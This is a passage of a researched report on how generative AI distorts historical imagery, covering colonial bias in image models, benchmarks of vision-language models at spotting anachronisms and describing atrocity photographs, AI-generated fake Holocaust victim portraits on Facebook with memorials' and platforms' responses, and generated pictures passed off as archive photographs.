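Hellmann largely accepts the facts behind a common defence of the models, which is that they repeat the pictures that survive and that colonisers made most of the pictures of colonised people. Museums have revised their exhibitions, but the old images remain in online collections, often without an explanation of who made them and why. He considers it highly likely that Sora learned from them, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training data. *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* found that many of Stable Diffusion's pictures, especially of immigration and citizenship, seemed to be set in the 1800s and 1900s, and suggests expired copyrights as one possible reason.

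This explains the sepia portrait well, but the valley less well. Gully painted in the 19th century, so his landscapes are not a record of the 1700s. Artists on Cook's voyages drew pā in the 1760s and 1770s, so the colonisers' own archive contains the pā that Sora left out. The same is true of Blixen, who was photographed with a lion she had shot.

Māori chiefs and representatives of the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, but nobody drew the scene at the time, according to *Te Tiriti o Waitangi i roto i ngā mahinga toi* in Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia. The page reproduces a 1939 painting by Marcus King. A model that generates an image of the signing can only imitate what later artists imagined. Roland Meyer makes a similar point in DIZH's *AI-generated history videos*, saying that models also learn from films and computer games and reproduce how people imagine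 an era.

Other errors contradict the historical record. In Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024), Midjourney responded to the prompt "King Leopold II of Belgium colonizes Congo" by drawing the king, under whose rule huge numbers of Congolese people died, as a Black man. The prompt "British slave trader" produced Black people in 96 of 100 pictures, according to the reprint in The Elephant. Surviving photographs of Leopold and portraits of British slave traders show white men. The most likely explanation is that "Congo" and "slave" appear mostly in captions of pictures of Black people, much as "migrant" seems to have outweighed Lange's photograph. The generated images make the victims of colonialism look like its perpetrators, an error the model would not have learned from colonial archives.

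Even where the archive explains why a picture looks the way it does, the picture isn't necessarily accurate. Sora's portrait repeats colonial photographers' choices without the photographers' names, so a viewer has no reason to ask who chose the cloak.

To separate the archive's bias from the model's, researchers need a model whose training pictures are known. Uppsala University's *Synthetic Pasts* project, which runs from 2026 to 2028, plans to train open models and study the historical images they make. Researchers could also train a model only on photographs from the 1930s. If the mobile phones disappeared from its images but women in them still mostly stood beside cars, the phones would have come from modern training data, and the poses from the old photographs or the model's exaggeration of them. Comparing the share of passive women in the training set with the share in the output would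 show whether the model had exaggerated the pattern.

Hellmann doubts that technical fixes will be enough. Developers could add archives that Māori communities curate, but he argues that this is acceptable only if those communities control how their images are used. Balancing Sora's output would require someone to decide what a fair picture of colonial rule is, which is a political question. Filters could remove evidence of colonial violence along with the worst stereotypes. Midjourney refused a quarter of the human-zoo photographs, which suggests that this risk is real.

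He puts more hope in users who understand how the models work and write better prompts, and some people already use these tools to show history from a Māori perspective. Better prompts will mostly help people who know the history, because someone who has never heard of pā won't notice that they are missing from the valley or think to ask for them.

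## Whether software can recognise an object from the wrong period

People who don't know enough history to spot an error in a picture could ask a vision-language model to check it. Archives could use this help too, as *ArchiveGPT* (Abele, Anders and colleagues, 2025) reports that photographic collections are growing faster than people can catalogue them. Before using a model this way, an archive or a platform would want to know whether it can detect errors such as a jeep in a photograph labelled 1905.

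### A drone over France

*AnachroBench*, from November 2026, tests whether software can recognise one modern object added to a real photograph. The photographs come from Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, France, Russia, Korea, China and Japan. Google's Gemini models discarded photographs without clear signs of their period, chose an object that would look natural in each remaining scene, and inserted it. The 45 objects, including golf carts, helicopters and traffic cones, all came into wide use after 1930. Two people then checked each altered picture for faults such as a wrong size or visible editing. They kept 1,600 of the 3,489 pictures, each paired with its original.

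The researchers asked 18 vision-language models two yes-or-no questions about every picture. For a French photograph with an inserted drone, the questions are whether there is a drone in the image, and whether the scene is consistent with France between 1870 and 1919. The answers produce three measures:

- Inserted object perception is the share of pairs for which the model answers the object question correctly both times, with "no" for the original and "yes" for the altered picture.
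- Era-country consistency is the share of pairs for which it answers the scene question correctly both times, with "yes" for the original and "no" for the altered picture.
- Conditional consistency covers only the altered pictures in which the model found the object:

$$\text{conditional consistency} = \frac{\text{object found and scene rejected}}{\text{object found}}$$

In the published example, a model confirms that the picture contains a drone and then accepts the scene as France between 1870 and 1919. The picture therefore counts in the denominator (pictures in which the model found the object) but not in the numerator (those it then rejected as wrong for the period). A model that found the drone in 50 pictures and rejected 40 of them would score 80%.

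These are the results for people and six of the models. The first two columns combine the published scores for the eight countries, and the last comes from a control experiment with objects that suit the period.

| | Object question right | Scene question right | Modern object rejected once found | Period object accepted once found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 88% | 88.9% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 80% | 92.2% | 93.5% |
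| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 82% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 56% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 66% | 73.8% | 99.6% |
| CogVLM2-19B | 78% | 50% | 63.7% | – |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 93% | 20% | 22.8% | – |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than people on conditional consistency, but people scored higher on the scene question, where both pictures of a pair count, so the first result doesn't make Gemini the better checker. The comparison is also rough, because three people judged 40 pairs per country while the models judged all 1,600.

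Conditional consistency also leaves out every object that a model missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the object question wrong for 37% of the pairs, so its score of 80.7% overstates how well it recognises objects from the wrong period. For an archive, a drone that the model misses is as bad as one that it detects but accepts as belonging to the period.

Of the 14 open models, all but CogVLM2-19B (63.7%) and InternVL3.5-14B (62.6%) scored below 50% on conditional consistency. Finding an object and judging it out of period are evidently different skills. In most countries, Llama 3.2 11B was the best of all 18 models at finding objects, yet it accepted more than three quarters of the scenes in which it had found one.

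A model might reject an altered picture because it detects traces of editing. To test this, the researchers used the same method to insert objects that suited the period and kept 572 of the resulting pictures. The four commercial models accepted between 84.3% and 99.6% of them, so editing alone can't explain why they rejected the modern objects. GPT-4o hardly ever rejected a suitable object but accepted a quarter of the modern ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made both mistakes fairly often.

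### Why a model accepts what it has found

Some objects are much harder than others. Averaged over all 18 models, conditional consistency was 59.9% for helicopters but 20.1% for traffic cones, although the models were nearly as good at finding the cones. Either the models lack information about when traffic cones came into use, or they don't use the cone when they assess the whole scene.

The researchers examined this using six models and 84 difficult pairs. For each pair, all six models had earlier found the object and accepted the original photograph, but at least four had wrongly accepted the altered one. This time the models had to give evidence for their judgment of the altered picture. They mentioned the object in 165 of 175 right answers (94.3%) but only 28 of 329 wrong ones (8.5%). The researchers take this as a sign that models often fail to use what they have perceived.

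The contrast is weaker evidence for this than it looks, though the claim may be true. The object is the only thing wrong with the scene, so a correct answer has little else to cite. An explanation of why a scene fits its period will naturally list the details that do fit, such as hats and carriages. 20 of the 28 exceptions came from Llama 3.2 11B, which could mention the object and still accept the scene.

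In a second experiment on the same pairs, the researchers added a note to the scene question that named the object and gave the period when people invented or adopted it. GPT-4o went from 10.7% of pairs right to 92.9%, and both Gemini models passed 91%. Llama 3.2 11B stayed at 4.8%, and CogVLM2-19B fell from 4.8% to 1.2%. So the commercial models could compare an object's date with the photograph's once they had both, but some of the open models still couldn't. The note also pointed out the object, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o improved because of that or because of the date. Testing a note that named the object without dating it would help to settle this.

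### Place, and smaller errors of period

AnachroBench tests for errors of era, not place. The scene question names a country, but a helicopter would be wrong in 1905 whether the scene was in Korea or France. The test includes nothing like Norwegian mountains behind Copenhagen, the kind of error that Stable Diffusion seems prone to.

The errors are also obvious, because an inserted object belongs to a later period everywhere in the world and the rest of the photograph is real. The researchers left out objects that reached some countries later than others, since judging those would take expert knowledge of each country. In a generated picture, by contrast, a coat, a kerb and a shop sign may each be wrong by twenty years.

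Gemini models helped to build AnachroBench and then scored highest on it. This could be a coincidence, or their role in building the test could have given them an advantage. When the researchers had an OpenAI model insert the objects instead, the two Gemini models still scored highest of the 11 models retested, with 94.6% and 95.8% on conditional consistency. However, Gemini had still filtered the photographs and chosen the objects. The four commercial models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and are older than the Gemini 3 models that helped to build the test. Newer models may well do better, but AnachroBench has no scores for them.

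*GTPred* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence on place from slightly newer models. It asked models for the year and location of 370 photographs from a website that explains the answers to a guessing game. The location score, out of 1, gives 0.2 each for the right country and state and 0.3 each for the right city and exact place. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.85 for location and 0.88 for time, which was also scored out of 1. GPT-5.1 scored 0.77 and 0.73, and the best open model 0.70 and 0.59.

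These models can evidently infer a lot from a real photograph. But a game needs pictures with enough clues to make guessing possible, and many archive photographs have fewer. Li, Chen and Wang also didn't include any pictures that combine parts of different places. A model that recognises Copenhagen from a church tower might not flag the mountains behind it as an error.

Small differences in period are harder to recognise. Ranjan, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, asked ten models 600 multiple-choice questions about Indian artefacts, from prehistory to modern times. The best model, GPT-5.2, was right 92.1% of the time when identifying materials that did not yet exist, but it put four objects in the correct order only 37.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for guessing. The question about materials may be easier partly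 because a modern material is wrong for most of the objects, whatever the picture shows.

Ranjan and colleagues also noticed that models tended to judge worn objects as older than well-preserved ones. GPT-5.2, for example, dated a well-preserved Bronze Age seal later than a weathered sculpture that is at least 2,000 years younger. If models treat photographs the same way, artificial scratches and sepia could lead them to date a generated picture earlier than its contents suggest.

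### Rating pictures of ancient Rome

A platform might want a score for historical quality instead of a list of wrong objects. Ströbel, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bringing Rome to Life*, compared such scores from people and models. They wrote 100 prompts based on scholarly texts about two Roman events and had DALL·E 3 generate six pictures for each. One event was the triumph, a victory procession, and the other was the Lupercalia, a festival at which nearly naked men ran about striking people with strips of goat hide. A group of 21 history students and three models rated how well the pictures matched their prompts, from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for the 544 pictures with a usable score:

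| Rater | Triumph | Lupercalia |
|---|---|---|
| History students | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4o | 4.09 | 3.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.91 | 3.81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.60 | 3.03 |

GPT-4o and Claude rated the images clearly more favourably than the students did. Gemini rated the triumph slightly more favourably and the Lupercalia less favourably, so its overall average was almost the same as the students'. Models can also be too strict with historical pictures. In TempViz, GPT-5 rejected most of the correct pictures of buildings.

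Generous ratings would be easy to correct, for instance by subtracting half a point from each. The bigger problem is that GPT-4o and the students often preferred different pictures. When choosing the better of two pictures made from the same prompt, they agreed 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement may come from differences among the students. Few pictures were rated by more than one student, so Ströbel and colleagues could not calculate how often students agreed with each other.

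The ratings also measure how well an image matches its prompt, not whether it is historically accurate. A picture of Pompey's triumph can include the chariot, captives and cheering crowd described in the prompt and still show the wrong armour. The study is therefore a reason to distrust automatic scores, but it doesn't measure how well models judge historical accuracy.

### Describing photographs of atrocities and protests

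Explaining an old photograph requires a model to recognise what happened in it, which takes more than spotting a modern object. In *Century*, Akbulut, Robinson and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 sensitive images from Wikipedia, mostly photographs, on subjects such as war, oppression and reform. Four models described the images and their historical context. For a sample of 63 images, people judged that GPT-4o had identified the subject correctly and specifically in 45.5% of its descriptions, compared with 24.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 12.2% for Claude 3 Opus.

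Many of the pictures are hard to identify without a caption. One shows a present-day monastery because a battle once took place there. The models usually gave an answer anyway. One identified the Syrian town of Hama after the massacre of 1982 as Hiroshima after the atomic bomb. Another mistook China's Northern Expedition of the 1920s for the German invasion of Poland. A third was given a group portrait of marines on Iwo Jima but described Rosenthal's photograph of the flag-raising.

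In these three cases the model substituted a more famous event or picture. *Mandela-Bench* (2026), which tests models on altered versions of well-known photographs, paintings and film stills, concludes that they rely on the memorised original instead of the image they are given. A model that does this could miss an object that someone has added to a famous photograph.

Akbulut and colleagues also had models grade the descriptions. The automatic grades were higher than the human ones for all four models and on all six criteria that both groups used. For example, the automatic graders found no loaded language in 76.5% of GPT-4o's descriptions, while people found none in 36.5%. Part of the gap may come from a difference in samples, because the models graded descriptions of all 1,500 images and people did not. People also agreed with one another much less about loaded language than about whether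 a description had identified the subject.

Models make similar errors when cataloguing museum objects. In *Pothen*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, mostly small ones, for the title, culture, period, origin and maker of 750 objects. Each model got all five right for between 2% and 8% of the objects. One model correctly named the Union Porcelain Works, an American company, as the maker of a dish but classed the dish as European because of its style.

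### Which checks are worth automating

The best-supported use is a first search for obviously modern objects in pictures that already have a date, with a person reviewing what the model flags. How well this works depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose 100 pictures out of 10,000 contain a modern object. At the rates in the last two columns of the AnachroBench table, Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag 92 of them along with about 640 pictures that have no modern object, so only one flag in eight would be correct. GPT-4o would flag 74 of them along with about 40 pictures that have none, so two flags in three would be correct. An archive with few reviewers might therefore prefer GPT-4o despite its lower score. These numbers are only a guide, since the rates leave out objects that the models missed, and GPT-4o's false alarm rate is based on about two pictures.

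The experiment with dated objects suggests a better procedure than asking about the whole scene. A model could list the objects in a picture, look up when each came into use, and compare those dates with the label. HistVis does part of this by using a separate question for each suspicious object. The full procedure would miss any object the model didn't detect, and nobody has tested it on AnachroBench.

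An estimated year and place could help a cataloguer decide where to look when a photograph has no label, but the evidence doesn't support entering the estimate in the catalogue unchecked. It gives even less support for relying on automatic scores for historical quality or unsupervised descriptions of atrocities. An archive also can't assume a picture is accurate just because a model found nothing wrong with it. Sora's empty New Zealand valley would presumably pass a search for modern objects, because it misleads by leaving out gardens and pā.

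## Invented photographs of Holocaust victims

An AI-generated portrait of a girl in a 1940s dress can contain no modern objects and still be false, because the girl never existed. Since spring 2025, Facebook pages have posted large numbers of such pictures as photographs of people the Nazis imprisoned or murdered. Journalists and memorials call these pictures AI slop, a term for generated content mass-produced to attract clicks and advertising money.

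### Real names with invented faces

The Auschwitz Memorial, the museum at the site of the former camp, posts photographs and short biographies of victims. In May 2025 it complained that the Facebook page "90's History" was copying the names, dates and biographies but replacing the photographs with AI-generated portraits. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* describes one example, Helena Waterman-de Jong, a Dutch Jewish woman whom the Germans deported to Auschwitz in 1942. The Memorial had shared a grainy photograph of her, and the page replaced it with a polished, stylised portrait.

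Other posts invented the victims as well as the photographs. AFP checked two of them for CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm* (2025). One was "Yvette Kahn", who supposedly died at Auschwitz, but no database of victims lists anyone of that name who died there. The other was "Hannelore Kaufmann", a curly-haired girl on a tricycle, supposedly a 13-year-old from Berlin who also died at Auschwitz. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust remembrance centre, has a record of a girl called Hanni Lore or Hannelore Kaufmann, but she lived in western Germany and died at Sobibor.

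The Memorial reported "90's History" and another page to Meta, Facebook's owner, which replied that the content broke none of its rules. In August 2025 the BBC asked Meta about several profiles that had posted such pictures. Meta then removed a number of pages and groups for spam and inauthentic behaviour, such as impersonating other organisations. These included some that the Memorial had flagged in June. Meta still said that the pictures themselves did not violate its content policies.

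### The open letter of January 2026

On 13 January 2026 German memorials, archives and museums published an open letter to the platforms, which appears in full in Dachau Concentration Camp Memorial Site's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). The first signatories included the memorials at Bergen-Belsen, Buchenwald and Neuengamme and the Jewish Museum Berlin. Institutions outside Germany joined later, among them the Mauthausen memorial in Austria. They asked platforms to:

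- look for AI content that distorts history themselves, without waiting for users to report it;
- let users report such content as misinformation;
- exclude accounts that spread it from every programme that pays creators;
- label all AI-generated content, and remove it if the label is missing;
- work with memorials, archives and experts on better detection.

According to CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day* (2026), TikTok told the memorials that it wanted to stop paying the accounts and to introduce "automated verification". By 27 January no American social media company had answered the memorials. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, supported labelling the images, removing them "when necessary" and stopping accounts from earning money from them.

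Meta told German television that it had deleted some accounts for inauthentic behaviour, that AI content was technically hard to detect, and that it excluded users who broke its community standards from its payment programmes, according to Amateur Photographer's *Historians alarmed by fake AI Holocaust photos on Facebook* (2026). This does not meet the memorials' demand about money, because a page will not lose its income just for posting an invented victim if the image breaks no content rule.

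### Survivors in Australia

By August 2026 the pages were also inventing childhood photographs of living Holocaust survivors. For *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, a fact-check published by the news agency AAP, Summers showed one such post to Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland. Kraus said the picture, which supposedly showed him at age eight, did not look like him and lacked the glasses he wore then.

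According to the post, Kraus was born in Czechoslovakia in 1936 and deported to Theresienstadt and then Auschwitz. The year and country of birth were both wrong, and he never reached Auschwitz, because his train changed course after bombs destroyed a bridge. His memoir is called *Slow Train to Auschwitz*, so whoever or whatever wrote the post may have known little more than the title. Kraus described the result as "made up, but not totally".

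Relatives of two other survivors, Olga Horak and Eddie Jaku, also rejected the pictures. A portrait captioned as Regina Zielinski, whom the Germans sent to Sobibor at 17, seems to be based on a photograph of a different survivor. Only someone who knew the person would notice some of these mistakes. For example, a boy without glasses is plausible in 1944, but Kraus himself said that the boy should have been wearing them.

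### A birthday cake and a concert hall

The Germans deported Léon Gorfinkel, a French Jewish boy, to Auschwitz on 2 September 1942 and murdered him. PetaPixel's *Auschwitz Museum Asks Facebook Page to Stop Making AI Pictures* shows two pictures of him side by side. In the Memorial's photograph, a boy with short hair looks straight at the camera. In the version from "90's History", he wears a suit and holds a birthday cake with lit candles.

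A French boy of the time could have had such a suit and cake. But no source mentions the cake, and the Memorial's spokesman, Pawel Sawicki, told AFP that the museum generally has no information about how these people lived. The generated picture mainly changes the theme, turning a record of the boy's existence into a birthday scene that encourages viewers to feel sorry for him. The cake may have more to do with Facebook conventions than with life in France. PetaPixel compares such posts with a familiar type of bait in which a woman sits alone beside a cake she has baked for her own 42nd birthday.

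"90's History" also posted a picture of the Auschwitz orchestra. Auschwitz did have prisoner orchestras, which the SS forced to play while columns of forced labourers marched out to work and back. The generated picture shows men in overly clean uniforms performing in a pristine concert hall, with no sign of coercion. Music is a recurring subject in these posts. The BBC reproduces a picture of a young girl in striped pyjamas playing the violin, and Daily Tribune's *AI slop presents revisionist Holocaust take* (2026) mentions a Czech violinist called "Hank", whom the camp museum identified as an invention.

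Some pictures contain more obvious errors. In one that supposedly shows Bergen-Belsen, a soldier kneels over a dead prisoner who has three legs, and the name of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, is visible in the corner. In another, supposedly from Dachau, a victim's ribcage is outside his body. Such anatomical errors reveal that a picture is fake, but they are not historical errors, and better models will make fewer of them. Even without the third leg, the Bergen-Belsen picture would show a tender moment over a single body in a camp where British troops found thousands of unburied dead.

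A TikTok video titled "Asked AI to show me what it was like as a prisoner of Auschwitz", which received more than 74,000 likes, shows prisoners with rosy faces and fairly comfortable bunks. Sofia Thornblad, chief curator of a museum of Jewish art in Tulsa, called it a "fantasy-land Auschwitz". The bunks come from photographs like the one of the little camp at Buchenwald, but the video leaves out the hunger and crowding that made those photographs famous.

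### A hundred posts from one summer

The most systematic evidence comes from Possin, in *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, which the Neuengamme memorial in Hamburg published in 2026. Possin collected 50 images and 50 videos that 60 Facebook accounts had posted between 1 June and 7 August, and coded what they showed:

| Content | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Prisoners in striped clothing | 81% |
| Barbed wire or fences | 69% |
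| Wooden barracks from outside | 65% |
| Perpetrators | 41% |
| Allied soldiers | 40% |
| Prisoners helping or comforting one another | 33% |
| Grateful prisoners with their liberators | 28% |
| A child or teenager as the focus | 24% |
| Dead or badly injured prisoners | 11% |
| Forced labour | 10% |

The stripes, wire and barracks seem to be one of the generic icons that van Noord and Garcia suspected image generators have. Each element is authentic, but together they show only people who entered a camp as prisoners. The SS murdered most of the Jews it brought to Auschwitz soon after they arrived, and those victims never wore the uniform or slept in the barracks. In the nearly 200 photographs that SS men took of arrivals at Birkenau in 1944, most people wear their own coats and headscarves, and many carry bundles. Only 8% of the posts in Possin's sample include suitcases or bags.

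The posts also show a narrow range of weather. Deep mud appears in 45 of them and snow in 13, but none shows strong sunshine, even though the camps also operated in summer. In the videos, prisoners speak English in eight cases and German in two, although hardly any prisoners came from English-speaking countries. The use of English fits the intended audience, since 95% of the captions are in English.

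Possin concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down, whereas the signatories of the open letter accused such content of minimising and trivialising the crimes. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation for the Buchenwald and Mittelbau-Dora memorials, has also pointed to pictures of well-fed prisoners. In Possin's sample the suffering is usually visible, but someone then shares bread, holds a hand or arrives with a tank. Prisoners did help one another, and Allied soldiers did free the survivors, but when these scenes dominate, rescue seems normal, even though most victims were never rescued.

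The percentages describe this sample, not Facebook as a whole. Possin began by searching for Neuengamme, deliberately limited posts from the busiest accounts, and reports no check by a second coder. His figures for reach need the most caution. The median post had 115 likes and the most popular had 2,307, whereas the BBC had found pictures with tens of thousands of likes and shares a year earlier. Possin infers that the danger lies in the number of posts rather than the success of any one. He may be right, but he filtered his searches for recent posts, some of which had probably had little time to collect likes.

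### How the pages make money

Meta pays selected creators according to how many views and reactions their posts get. The BBC traced many of the Holocaust pictures to a network of people in Pakistan who exchanged advice on earning money this way. It also found accounts in India, Vietnam, Thailand and Nigeria producing AI slop. One account in the network, under the name Abdul Mughees, displayed screenshots of purported earnings of $20,000 from several such schemes. The BBC could not verify these earnings.

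Fazal Rahman, who makes his living from this kind of work but said he made no Holocaust pictures, estimated that a view from the West was worth eight times as much as one from Asia. He thought a page with 300,000 followers could earn $1,000 a month with content for Western viewers. At that rate per follower, the median account in Possin's sample, with about 8,400 followers, would earn $28 a month. That would explain why people run many pages and post constantly. Some history pages posted more than 50 times a day.

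The Holocaust seems almost interchangeable with other subjects for these creators. Rahman did not know the word "Holocaust" when the BBC first asked him about it. In a tutorial the BBC watched, a creator asked a chatbot for important historical events to post about, and its list included the Holocaust. Martin Degeling of AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, told AFP that creators have to keep changing topics to provoke emotional reactions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) describes the same business with very different content, run by a man in Pakistan who had earned thousands from Facebook pages with racist videos for British viewers.

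Creators often take over existing pages to start with an audience. The page "90's History" had previously posed as the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's office. Another page still carried the name of The Two Pennies, a pub in north-east England whose account someone had hacked. By July 2025, people in Sri Lanka were running it, and it had 23,000 followers. "Whispers of History" began in March 2024 under a personal name, Indah Setiani, and changed its name twice in 2025.

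These findings come largely from Facebook's page transparency feature, which lists a page's former names and its managers' locations. This information can mislead. For example, the page "90's History" gave its location as the United States and its manager as a company that did not exist. A payment scheme also does not explain every post. Makhortykh (2026), in *The Mnemonic Paradox*, points out that many creators are anonymous and that their motives probably include self-expression, money and Holocaust denial.

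### Harm done and harm feared

False details are the best-documented harm. Kraus can list the errors in his own biography, and Yad Vashem's record contradicts the story of Hannelore Kaufmann. It is less clear how many people believe such posts. DW's *The fake Auschwitz images distorting Holocaust history* (2025) reports that many users recognise the pictures as fake but that some do not. In Possin's sample, commenters on about one post in five pointed out that AI had made it.

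Chajka Brander, who was 100 years old in 2025, lost her whole family in the Holocaust. Guards took all her family photographs, and she no longer remembers the face of her father, whom she saw shot. Her granddaughter Shaina told AFP that the generated portraits seemed almost like mockery, as though anyone could "artificially recreate that loss". Robert Williams of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance told the BBC that survivors felt their efforts to educate people had not been enough.

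The posts also compete with genuine material. In a January 2026 statement reproduced by the British MP Onwurah (2026), the Auschwitz Memorial complained that a Facebook search for "Auschwitz" returned a growing number of fabricated images. Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, told AFP that some sites were posting such content once a minute. Neither gives the share of results that are false.

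Invented photographs could help Holocaust deniers, but so far this is mostly a fear. Sawicki warned in May 2025, as The Peninsula reported, that if some victims are invented, "perhaps someone could claim that the whole thing is made up", but he did not name anyone who had. The signatories of the open letter go further, stating that some people make this content specifically to spread revisionist narratives. Wagner's well-fed prisoners could be an example, but no one can tell a maker's intention from a picture alone. An image model may draw healthy faces because most faces in its training data are healthy.

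Some people have begun to doubt genuine photographs, though how many is unknown. Sawicki told the BBC that people were already commenting under the Memorial's own posts that a real photograph was AI-generated. These comments do not show that the fake pictures caused the doubt, which would take an experiment to establish. LMU's *Fighting Deepfakes* describes a worse possibility, that political groups will deliberately dismiss authentic documents as AI fabrications.

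### Generated witnesses in teaching

In their open letter, the memorials wrote that AI can serve historical and political education, provided that society develops ethical standards for it. The National Holocaust Centre and Museum in Britain interviewed 11 survivors for its "Forever Project". Visitors can now use AI to talk to Steven Mendelsson, who came to Britain as a child on the Kindertransport and has since died. Marc Cave, the director, told AFP that the museum's rule is to treat the technology as if it were the real person.

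Makhortykh sees promise in more responsive avatars of survivors and in chatbots that draw on good sources, if developers build them responsibly. Williams is warier, and told the BBC that even respectful uses could add to a sense that Holocaust history is fabricated. Ginsburg condemned such avatars as sacrilege in *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?* (June 2026), after Germany's Social Democrats had used AI to make a woman persecuted by the Nazis speak.

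An avatar based on an interview can draw on what the survivor really said, but a generated scene has no such basis. The argument for generating one is that much of what happened in the camps was never photographed, and a reconstruction could help students picture it. The Auschwitz Memorial objects to pictures that imitate documentary photography: "Camp photographs from Auschwitz are not illustrations; they are evidence." A drawing or a visibly artificial model would largely avoid this objection, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

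The image could still be wrong. Without guidance, an image model would probably fill the gaps with the striped uniforms, barbed wire and mud common in the Facebook posts. A teacher would need a historian to specify and check the clothes, the building and the season, and to mark what is guesswork. Possin advises memorials to rely on the authenticity of real places and people rather than compete with slop on its own terms.

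### Why the pictures stay online

In April 2026, Meta's director of content policy, Ben Good, said the company removes Holocaust denial and distortion "not because it's false, which it is, but because it's antisemitic", according to Jewish Insider (2026). A post that mourns an invented girl on a tricycle expresses no hatred of Jews, which is presumably why Meta leaves it up. The memorials have asked for a way to report such posts as misinformation. That would close this gap, but someone at Meta would then have to decide whether a victim existed.

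Facebook allows photorealistic AI pictures but expects them to be labelled. In Possin's sample, Meta had labelled 52% of the images and 16% of the videos. On 9 August 2026 the Auschwitz Memorial again complained that platforms were letting fabricated pictures spread without effective moderation or clear warnings. *AI-Generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (Leibniz-HBI, 2026) quotes the media researcher Jan-Hinrik Schmidt, who thinks platforms have little interest in regulating any content. He thinks this is because Donald Trump and others in the United States quickly call such regulation an attack on free expression.

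The European Union could put more pressure on them. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content, and the largest ones must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany, but posting a false portrait with a sympathetic caption is not denial, so the duty to reduce wider risks seems more relevant here. Weimer reminded the platforms of these obligations in January 2026. The following month, Bildungsstätte Anne Frank's *Ein Social-Media-Verbot wird Desinformation und Propaganda nicht stoppen* (2026) called on governments to enforce the Act more consistently and extend it.

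Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen* revisited the open letter in October 2026 and reported funding but no penalty for any platform. The German government had given €100,000, and Google's charitable arm €300,000, to the Global Authentic Memory Initiative, which helps archives prove that their digitised documents are unaltered. Dachau and Flossenbürg have tested the system. It could help a memorial respond when someone calls a real photograph fake, but it does not remove images of invented victims from Facebook.

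## Generated photographs and films passed off as archive material

The people running the Facebook pages about invented Holocaust victims presented their pictures as real from the start. A generated picture can also be published with an accurate caption and then copied without it by other people or a search engine, as happened with a picture of Tank Man taking a selfie.

### A selfie in front of a tank

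Around March 2023, someone on a Reddit forum for images made with Midjourney posted a selfie of a Chinese man in front of a tank. The poster was always clear that AI had made it, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image of Tiananmen Square’s Tank Man Rises to the Top* (2023). By September, it was Google's first result for "tank man", according to 404 Media's *First Google Search Result for Tiananmen Square “Tank Man” Is AI Generated* (2023).

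Google removed the picture from the top of its results after 404 Media asked about it. A spokesperson said the rules for this search feature don't allow inaccurate content on topics of public interest. It remained unclear why Google's software had selected the picture.

Reddit users saw the image among other Midjourney pictures, but Google showed it without that context. Anyone who knew that phones had no cameras in 1989 could still recognise the joke. A more ordinary scene, such as the same man walking home, would have contained no such clue.

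Google has made similar mistakes with art. 404 Media's *Google Serves AI Slop as Top Result* describes a search for Hieronymus Bosch in which the top result was a generated version of his *Garden of Earthly Delights*, taken from a blog of AI slop. The Daily Dot's *The top search image result for Van Gogh is AI-generated* reports a similar case involving a portrait of Van Gogh.

### The Wright brothers without a propeller

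In an October 2024 report carried by The Globe Post (2024), the news agency AFP described a sepia picture from Facebook of two fresh-faced blond men in front of an old biplane. They were supposed to be Orville and Wilbur Wright at the time of their first powered flight. Archive photographs show Orville with a moustache and Wilbur as the taller of the two, both in flat caps. *Fake AI history photos cloud the past*, the Hürriyet Daily News version of the report, adds that the plane in the picture has no propeller. The real plane had two, mounted behind the wings, so a viewer would need to know where to look for them.

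In *AI used to generate fake history photos*, a fact-check for the Australian agency AAP, Williams (2024) had found a similar picture, perhaps the same one, on a Facebook page called Past Perspectives that June. The caption describes a black-and-white photograph of the first flight, with the plane in the air against "a clear blue sky" and both brothers standing in the foreground. The brothers could not both have been standing there during the flight, because one of them was flying the plane. In the picture, however, the plane is on the ground. The caption resembles a prompt, and whoever ran the page may have pasted one in.

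The same page showed Henry Ford in his first car, supposedly in 1896, with a steering wheel, although the actual car had a tiller. Another picture showed the Abernathy brothers, two boys who had a motorcycle in 1913, with a later model. Past Perspectives had also posted a genuine photograph of the boys, and a user who checked that one would have had good reason to trust the rest.

Williams exposed the fakes by comparing them with real photographs, some of them from public libraries in Detroit and Boston. That works only if such photographs exist. Marina Amaral, an artist who colours old photographs, told AFP that generated pictures often show moments that were poorly documented or came before photography, but AFP's examples also include Jack Ruby shooting Lee Harvey Oswald in 1963, which American television broadcast live.

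Like Past Perspectives, cultural pages and private users often share such pictures, according to CIRICS's *On social networks, fake photos created by AI distort history*, a fuller version of the AFP report. Neither AAP nor AFP says how many people saw the generated Wright brothers imagery.

### The flag on Iwo Jima, now moving

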